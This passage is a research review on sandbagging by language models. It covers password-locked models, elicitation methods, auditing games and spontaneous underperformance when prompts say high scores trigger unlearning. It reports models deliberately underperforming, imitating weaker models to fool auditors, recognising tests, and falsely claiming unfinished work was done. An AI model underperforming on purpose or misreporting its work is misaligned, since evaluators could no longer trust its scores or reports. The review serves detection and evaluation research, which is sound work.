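They also found a form of steering that works on ordinary password-locked models. It sets one part of the model's activity to the value it has when the model answers honestly, rather than adding a push to it. This recovered 94% to 101% of the gap. In the models they examined, scores stayed low until the value was close to the honest one and then rose sharply, as if there were a threshold, so a push that fell short of it did nothing. But this method also failed on their circuit-broken model, and it needs some examples of honest behaviour to copy.

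A later comparison makes further training look less dependable. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested versions of the same two kinds of model in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*. They made these versions from a base model and from one already trained to follow instructions. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

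| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruction-trained | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the answer for the model | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Further training of all weights | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |
| Random noise in the weights | 16% | 16% | 0% | 0% |

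On the password-locked models, both kinds of prompting worked much better than further training, whose results also varied a lot between runs. This is probably because Niyigaba and colleagues used few demonstrations, while Greenblatt and colleagues had needed hundreds for multiple-choice questions. A few demonstrations are therefore enough only when each one contains a lot of work. None of these methods raised the instruction-trained, circuit-broken model far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

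In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) proposed adding random noise to a model's weights. Noise should make an honest model worse, but it might disrupt whatever makes a sandbagging model hold back, and so raise its score. They reported strong evidence that this worked on many models. But Le and colleagues later found that noise recovered at most 3% of the gap in the eleven password-locked models. Noise may work better on models prompted to do badly than on models trained to do so.

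### Investigators who did not know which models to suspect

In all these experiments, the researchers knew which model was hiding something. Real testers don't have that knowledge, so Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, set two teams against each other. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless they received a password. The other three did not hold back, though two of them had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages. The other team had to work out which models were holding back, and on which tests.

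They had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine activations. They then had another 80 hours in which they could also train the models. The table shows how likely they thought it was that each model was holding back.

| Model | Actual behaviour | Before training it | After the training phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tests | 25% | 96% |
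| Oak | Underperformed on hacking exercises only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

They judged one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Their estimates are probably more extreme than their real beliefs, because a sandbagging model counted as caught only if their estimate was at least 90%. But the first report also stated that Cedar was the only model fit for release.

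Reading Cedar's answers did not reveal that it was hiding a skill, because its mistakes looked like those of a weaker model. When asked how many musical instruments were in a list that included five trombones, Cedar counted the trombones as one instrument and answered 8 instead of 11. A small honest model made the same mistake with the trombones. Van der Weij and colleagues had reported only "mediocre success" at this kind of imitation in 2024, so the technique had evidently improved.

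Meanwhile, honest models came under suspicion. An AI reviewer found Baobab's 49.9% score on a science test suspicious, as if the model had aimed for half. Yew was a copy of a small model that the investigators already trusted, padded to look bigger. They expected more from a model of that size, so its ordinary failures seemed deliberate.

Prompting worked no better. The investigators tried solved examples and 16 other prompts, some of them irrelevant, such as Bible verses. Cedar improved less than Yew. Oak gained 8 percentage points on the hacking exercises, which correctly raised suspicion, but honest models gained about as much.

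Probes that the investigators had trained to tell honest statements from dishonest ones did best in the first phase. They gave Cedar high scores for deception on many tests, but double negatives also triggered high scores, and the probes did not work on Oak. The investigators did not trust the probes' results enough to act on them.

### Why training on correct answers did best

In the second phase, the investigators took one correct solution from a stronger model and trained each suspect on it repeatedly. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and they rose more on tests where it had held back more. The investigators had no time to do this for Oak on the hacking exercises, but when Taylor and colleagues tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 points. So training on one correct answer to the same kind of task undid the underperformance in both models.

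Training on other tasks was less reliable. Training on a single science answer raised Cedar's score by 17 points on the hacking exercises and by 41 at noughts and crosses. Oak, which held back on only one kind of task, gained almost nothing from training on other kinds. When the investigators saw no improvement on the hacking exercises after this training, they wrongly became less suspicious of Oak.

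Training the models not to refuse requests did not help. Refusals soon almost disappeared, but test scores generally fell. Cedar and Oak had been giving the answers a weaker model would give, not refusing, so rewarding them for not refusing did nothing to correct their wrong answers. Some earlier studies had recovered hidden skills this way, but their training examples were often much closer to the tests. Those examples may have helped by showing good answers to similar questions rather than by discouraging refusals.

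Training also raised some honest models' scores. Baobab gained 10 points on the science test, so the investigators remained suspicious of it. The small model that they trusted gained 10 points on a set of reasoning questions. At noughts and crosses, most models rose to nearly 100%. The opponent always replied to the same moves in the same way, so a model that had seen one successful game could repeat it. Unlike programming, that game could be solved completely by copying a single demonstration.

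The researchers may have exaggerated the smaller gains by saving the model at several points during training and keeping the version with the best test score. Suppose ten versions are equally good, and each answers half of 100 questions correctly on average. If their results vary independently, the best of the ten will look about 8 points better than it is. Testing the chosen version again on new questions would remove this error.

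Training raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by about 35 points, but the password raised it by only 13, so even this large gain overstated what the model had been hiding. The rest may be a new skill, or existing ability that the password did not bring out either. An investigator without the password would have seen only the gain from training.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing underperformance is easier than proving it. Training on correct answers can raise a low score whether it comes from sandbagging, laziness or a bad prompt, so a developer who wants to know what a model can do doesn't need to identify the cause. But the developer can't tell from the rise alone whether the model was deceiving its testers.

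The study has only two models that held back in the main game, both made from the same Llama model, and one team of investigators. In an easier trial game, the same approach of reading answers and trying prompts caught one of two sandbagging models and accused no honest ones. The final result of two out of five is therefore not an estimate of how often testers would succeed in practice, but it does show that a determined developer could fool capable investigators who have only a few weeks of working time.

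### A planted habit of leaving lists unfinished

The models described so far hid knowledge or skill. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) instead made one model lazy. It completed only some of the items on a list when its instructions indicated that nobody would review the reply. They gave four other models different bad habits, such as agreeing with a user's faulty reasoning. Each model had a matching model without the habit.

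Ten ways of prompting the models failed to tell the two groups apart. The researchers then trained every model on 450 examples that openly showed the bad habit, but let the training change only a small part of the weights. They expected a model that already had the habit to need less change to show it everywhere. This training separated the two groups for all five habits.

Laziness was the hardest habit to bring out. The difference between the two models was clearest when training could change 3% to 10% of the weights for most habits, but 10% to 50% for laziness. At 5%, even the lazy model struggled to learn the behaviour. Kane and colleagues suspect this was because the lazy examples were lists, while the others were ordinary prose.

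This method makes a hidden habit visible but, unlike retraining on correct answers, does not show how well the model could do without the habit. The researchers also did not compare it with other methods in a realistic audit like the one Taylor and colleagues ran.

They did try it on habits nobody had planted. An earlier search had found prompts that make Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, claim to have run code when it had not, much like the false reports Greenblatt described from Claude. When training could change only 5% of the adjustable weights, the model showed this behaviour at 64% of the level it reached with full training. For two behaviours the search had not found, lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs, the figure was zero. That is encouraging, but developers train models hard against both, which might be why they are difficult to learn. A better comparison would be another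 kind of false claim that the model doesn't normally make.

### Someone has to recognise good work

How a developer can retrain a model depends on whether people or programs can write or recognise correct answers. If someone can write them, the developer can train on them, although answers from another model may disrupt how a reasoning model works. If people or programs can only recognise a correct answer, the developer can use reinforcement learning, as long as the model sometimes produces one. If they can do neither, the developer has to hope that training on checkable tasks carries over to the rest, as it did with Cedar but not with Oak.

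*The Elicitation Game* and most of the auditing game used questions with known answers. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes between hiding dangerous skills and a harder case, in which a model holds back on safety work such as a security review. A person or a weaker model usually has to judge that work without an answer key.

Suppose a program has ten security flaws, and the reviewer can recognise only the seven easiest. A report that lists those seven will look complete. A report that lists all ten may score lower, because the reviewer could mistake the other three for false alarms. Reinforcement learning with this reviewer would not get the model to report those three, and might train it to leave them out.

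The same problem affects the research projects on which Greenblatt saw Claude skip the hardest parts. If the graders in training could not see that work was missing, retraining the model with similar graders would reward the same reports again. So retraining is least useful for low effort that poor grading may have caused. Better graders would help, and so might complaints from users who later discover that work is missing.

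In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) made models that resisted reinforcement learning meant to bring out their skills, but training on ordinary correct examples quickly restored those skills.

### How far planted habits resemble ordinary ones

Hidden skills may come back more easily in these experiments than elsewhere. Greenblatt and colleagues usually trained their models to do well at a task before hiding the ability, so the skill was fresh and well defined. A planted password also creates a simple rule about when to do badly, whereas an ordinary habit may depend on the situation in more complicated ways. In a small test with models that had learned the rule from the start of their training, recovery took two to four times as many examples, though still only a few.

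Taylor and colleagues expect that a model that holds back for its own reasons could be easier or harder to investigate than one trained to hold back. It might have to reason about when to do so, and investigators could notice this in its chain of thought. But it might also adapt when they try to bring out its abilities.

The best evidence for caution comes from Le and colleagues, who compared models prompted to do badly with models trained to do badly. The internal pattern that recovered nearly all the lost performance in one group was almost unrelated to the pattern in the other. Applying the prompted models' pattern to the trained models recovered about 0% of the gap. A method that works on one kind of deliberate underperformance can therefore fail when the same behaviour has a different origin.

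Laziness from ordinary training also differs from a password lock in that it is usually partial. GPT-5.6 Sol finished far more finance tasks in Codex than in SkillHorizon's own harness, and encouragement alone made Gemini 2.0 Flash build better towers. In that respect, a lazy model should be easier to improve than a password-locked one.

However, none of the retraining experiments tested whether a model can recover a hidden ability to persist with a long job. Training on one correct program restored a model's coding ability, but nobody has shown that training on one example of 81 finished pages would make a model finish another 81-page job. Such examples are also expensive to produce, and a model could learn from them to write more without checking more of its work.

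An easy first experiment would use Kane and colleagues' lazy model. They trained it to be lazier, but a researcher could instead train it on complete lists, count how many lists it needs before it stops leaving items out, and then test it on lists several times longer. Repeating this with an open model that became lazy through ordinary training would show whether deliberately trained laziness is a fair substitute for the kind that ordinary training produces.

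## Models that fail tests to avoid the consequences of passing

Researchers trained the models in those experiments to hold back, but other models have done so without such training, after reading that a good score would have consequences for them. In December 2024 Alexander Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception and sabotage, reported that some of the most advanced models of the time strategically underperformed. *Below-Chance Blindness* calls this behaviour "spontaneous", in contrast to underperformance that researchers ask for. In one of Apollo's tests, the models answered arithmetic questions both with and without a reason to score low.

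### The same questions with different consequences

*Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness* (Chaudhary, 2026) made the same kind of comparison with three models. Each model could open a file of easy multiple-choice arithmetic questions and a file of documentation about the test. According to one version of the documentation, a low score would trigger unlearning, which is further training meant to remove an ability. According to the other, a score above 50% would.

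| Model | Accuracy when a low score triggers unlearning | Accuracy when a high score triggers unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.2% | 93.8% |

Scores for Claude and GPT-4o mini barely changed. Llama got about 26 more questions wrong out of 600, which is probably too many to be due to chance.

If a model scores 60% on arithmetic under one notice and 95% under another, with the same questions and settings, it can evidently do the arithmetic, and the notice probably caused the drop. A low score alone would be much weaker evidence of sandbagging, since it could also come from a lack of ability or a low effort setting.

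Comparing the answers question by question helps to rule out bad luck. Suppose a model's score on 100 questions falls from 95 to 60 because 37 answers went from right to wrong and 2 went from wrong to right. If the changes were random slips, they would go in both directions about equally often, and a split at least this lopsided towards wrong answers would happen about once in 700 million tests.

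One of Chaudhary's notices gives the model a reason to do well and the other a reason to do badly, so a difference in scores could come from either notice. Equal scores don't prove that a model did its best, because it may have held back both times. Models built to underperform unless given a password, like those in the auditing game, would do equally badly under both notices.

The simple notice may also have been too weak to have much effect. With far more alarming notices, which another model helped write, accuracy on the arithmetic questions fell to between 4% and 26.5%.

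### Results for newer models

Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* (2025) reports that GPT-5 sometimes sandbagged to avoid losing capabilities that would help it achieve a long-term goal. GPT-5 was deceptive less often than o3, an earlier OpenAI model.

The next year's results looked better. OpenAI reports in its GPT-5.5 system card that Apollo gave the model two sets of questions, each with and without a reason to answer wrongly. The model answered every question correctly in all four cases. On another test, where it had a reason to score below 50%, it scored 99.6%. It was the first OpenAI model Apollo had tested that did not sandbag on any task in this group.

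GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy did not drop either when Apollo gave it a reason to answer wrongly, according to OpenAI's card for that model.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a different kind of test, in which OpenAI told the models to underperform. On multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both did worse, with accuracy falling from 84.8% to 68.9%. The test shows whether a model can sandbag on request but leaves open whether it would do so unasked. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably detect Astra sandbagging if the model tried to do so covertly.

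### When a model suspects a test

A model that answers honestly because it has recognised a test may behave differently when it believes the consequences are real. Developers look for signs of this recognition in the model's written reasoning. On the test that gave GPT-5.5 an incentive to score below 50%, in 52% of samples its reasoning showed at least moderate awareness that its alignment was being tested. Without the incentive, the share was 0%. The incentive meant to tempt the model therefore also revealed that it was being tested, and in some samples the model identified the test as one for sandbagging.

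GPT-5.5's high score doesn't depend on the samples in which it clearly recognised a test. It gave wrong answers in only 0.4% of all samples, so even if every wrong answer came from the 48% in which it showed little or no awareness of being tested, its accuracy there would still be about 99.2%. The score could still depend on suspicions that the model never wrote down.

GPT-5.6 Sol expressed awareness of alignment tests in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. OpenAI warns that the lower rate is not clearly an improvement, because the model may have been just as aware but shown it less. When it seemed to recognise a test, it often misunderstood the purpose. On one of Apollo's sandbagging tests, it was completely wrong about what the test measured in about 70% of samples. It may have behaved well there because it imagined it was taking a different test.

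Astra expressed awareness in 41.1% of Apollo's samples at one of its higher effort settings, and in 50.6% at the highest. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

These rates are hard to compare across rounds of testing. The three cards give different rates for GPT-5.5 (22.1%, 43% and 27.7%), probably because the tests, effort settings and model versions differed.

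Written reasoning that doesn't mention sandbagging is also becoming weaker evidence that a model isn't doing it. AISI estimated how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any reasoning, measuring difficulty by how long the problem would take a person. The estimate rose from 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol to 30.9 minutes for Astra, although AISI notes that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. A model that can solve such problems without written reasoning could also recognise a test, or decide to fail it, without writing that down.

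Anthropic has the same difficulty. It investigated awareness of being tested in Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, 2026). According to Zvi Mowshowitz's account of the later system card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 expressed more of this awareness than Opus 4.7 and Mythos. Data from Petri, an automated auditing tool, suggested the opposite, but Anthropic seemed confident that the Petri result was wrong.

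### Scores too low to be guesses

The check that clinicians use on people who may be feigning memory loss doesn't depend on what anyone says about their motives. On 100 questions with four options each, a person who guesses gets about 25 right. The standard deviation, which measures how much the score typically varies from one test to another, is

√(100 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 4.3

A score of 10 is about 3.5 standard deviations below 25, the average score from guessing. A guesser would score that low about once in 7,300 tests, so someone who does probably recognises many of the right answers and avoids them.

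Even people who are faking rarely score below chance, so clinicians combine several tests, most of which offer only two options. Checking for below-chance scores would also miss Astra, which scored 68.9%, far above chance, while underperforming as instructed.

Some models score below chance. Under the more alarming notices, GPT-4o mini got only 4% of Chaudhary's arithmetic questions right, when guessing among the ten options would give 10%. The model could work out each answer in writing before choosing a different one.

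*Below-Chance Blindness*, an April 2026 study, told three small models to underperform deliberately and act like a much weaker model. Each model got 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects and had to reply with a single letter and no reasoning. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below chance (10%), and the lowest score was 15.6%.

Two of the three models, Qwen and Phi, largely ignored the instruction to do badly. The third, Llama-3-8B, followed it by choosing options E and F in more than half of its answers. This raised its accuracy by 32.7 percentage points on physics questions where E was correct.

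Qwen and Phi could avoid right answers when given the more specific instruction to pick the least likely option. They scored below chance in most subjects, and Qwen got only 2.4% right in economics. They may not have connected "deliberately underperform" with finding the right answer and choosing another. Llama did not score below chance even with the more specific instruction.

*Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether Llama's preference for E and F came from the original order of the answer options by moving the options to new positions on 2,000 questions. Llama chose E 51.2% of the time before the change and 49.9% after it. With the options moved, it answered 72.1% of questions correctly when E was the right answer and 4.3% when A was.

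The evidence from individual questions was less clear. Cacioli had decided in advance that the model should choose the same letter on more than half of the questions after the options moved, but it did so on only 37.3%. The model seems to favour a group of positions without always picking the same one. Only one of the three models followed the instruction, so the pattern may not be common.

Position bias can also produce a false positive in the below-chance test. If a model nearly always answers D and few of the correct answers are D, it will score below chance even if it can't identify the correct answers. Testers can prevent this by spreading the correct answers evenly across the positions.

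Cacioli suggests treating a sudden preference for certain answer positions as a sign of sandbagging. This is easy to check and requires no access to the model's weights. But nobody knows how often other unusual prompts cause the same shift, and a model that chose its wrong answers by their content would not show the shift.

### A goal of its own, a hint in the prompt or a wish to stay helpful

If a model is clearly less accurate when the prompt describes the consequences of passing a test, there are several possible explanations. The model may have a goal of its own, such as keeping its abilities. It may have taken the description as a hint that the prompt's author wants wrong answers. Or it may have learned in training to be helpful, and be failing the test so that it can go on helping people.

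Many tests make the second explanation hard to rule out. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), the prompt states that the model's weights will be deleted if it shows dangerous knowledge and that it can avoid this by answering incorrectly. The prompt also includes an incorrect answer it could give. *Propensities Please* (2026) gives the model the goal of helping as many users as possible, then tells it to underperform covertly on tests that could end its ability to help them.

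| Test | Consequence of doing well | Goal in the prompt | Does the prompt ask for wrong answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaudhary, simple notice | Unlearning | None | No |
| *Monitorability as a Free Gift* | Deletion | None | It suggests them |
| *Propensities Please* | Loss of an ability | Helping users | It tells the model to underperform |
| *Below-Chance Blindness* | None | None | It tells the model to underperform |

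Telling a model to sandbag, or suggesting it, is fine if the purpose is to study how models sandbag or whether their reasoning reveals it. *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, for example, checks whether the model mentions the threat in its reasoning. But a wrong answer in such a test is poor evidence that the model has a goal of its own.

Llama's small drop in accuracy under Chaudhary's simple notice is more interesting because the prompt didn't give the model a goal or suggest answering incorrectly. But Llama's accuracy stayed far above the 50% threshold that would trigger unlearning, so the model was not consistently avoiding it.

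Chaudhary argues that the much larger drops under the alarming notices were more than instruction-following. The evidence comes from 2,419 questions that GPT-4o mini or Llama answered correctly under the ordinary notice but incorrectly under an alarming one. In 99.3% of these cases, the model's reasoning showed signs of sandbagging, and the model answered correctly again when Chaudhary replaced that reasoning with what it had written under the ordinary notice.

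This shows that the written reasoning led to the wrong answers, but not why the model reasoned that way. The replacement text already contained a correct solution, so it would probably have restored the right answer whether the model had been protecting itself or doing what the prompt seemed to call for.

A model's written reasoning doesn't always show whether it failed on purpose. *Propensities Please* counts an answer as sandbagged only if it is wrong and a second model, after reading the full transcript, judges that the error was deliberate. This excludes honest mistakes but misses any intention the model doesn't write down. Models also state plans that they don't carry out. On 78% of the science and technology questions it could answer, GPT-4o mini expressed an intention to fail after seeing an alarming notice but still gave the right answer. In one case it wrote that it would choose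 $25,300 to preserve itself, then submitted the correct answer, $23,000.

Apollo Research found that goals in the hidden instructions strongly influenced how deceptive GPT-5 was, which suggests that at least part of the behaviour comes from goals in the prompt. Such a goal can still lead to real sandbagging and give the tester a misleading score, but a developer can remove it much more easily than a goal that training has put into the weights.

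Further versions of the paired test could help separate the explanations by changing one thing about the notice at a time and checking whether accuracy still drops.

| Change to the test | If the model wants to keep its abilities | If it is following a hint | If it wants to stay helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks for its best answers whatever the consequences | Drop remains | Drop disappears | Drop may remain, for the sake of future users |
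| An equally good model will take over its users | Drop remains | Drop remains | Drop disappears |
| A high score has a trivial consequence, described in the same alarming tone | Drop disappears | Drop may remain | Drop disappears |

These predictions assume that the model believes the notice and that only one of the three explanations applies. A developer could also run the test on copies of the model saved at different stages of training. If the drop first appeared after the model was trained to be helpful, that would support the third explanation, although the same training makes models better at following hints.

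### Failing on purpose and stopping early

GPT-5.6 Sol submitted its 81-page job after 11 pages without being told of any consequences. To check whether a model stops early deliberately, a tester could give it the same job twice, telling it once that finishing will lead to unlearning and once that leaving pages out will. A model that stops out of habit would stop at about the same page both times. If it finished only when told that leaving pages out would lead to unlearning, the consequence would be affecting its behaviour.

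Failing on purpose may not save any work. A model has to find the right answer before it can reliably avoid it, and it has to make believable mistakes to pass for a weaker model. If accuracy falls but the reasoning stays the same length, low effort is a less likely cause. Shorter reasoning is harder to interpret, because a capable model may identify the answer to an easy question without writing anything.

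The two behaviours probably also have different origins in training. Training usually rewards high scores, so a model that failed on purpose would lose reward. But a model can gain reward by stopping early when a length penalty outweighs the chance of success, or by overselling unfinished work when the grader doesn't notice. GPT-5.5 did not sandbag on any of Apollo's tests, but when Apollo gave it an impossible programming task, it falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples, up from 7% for GPT-5.4.
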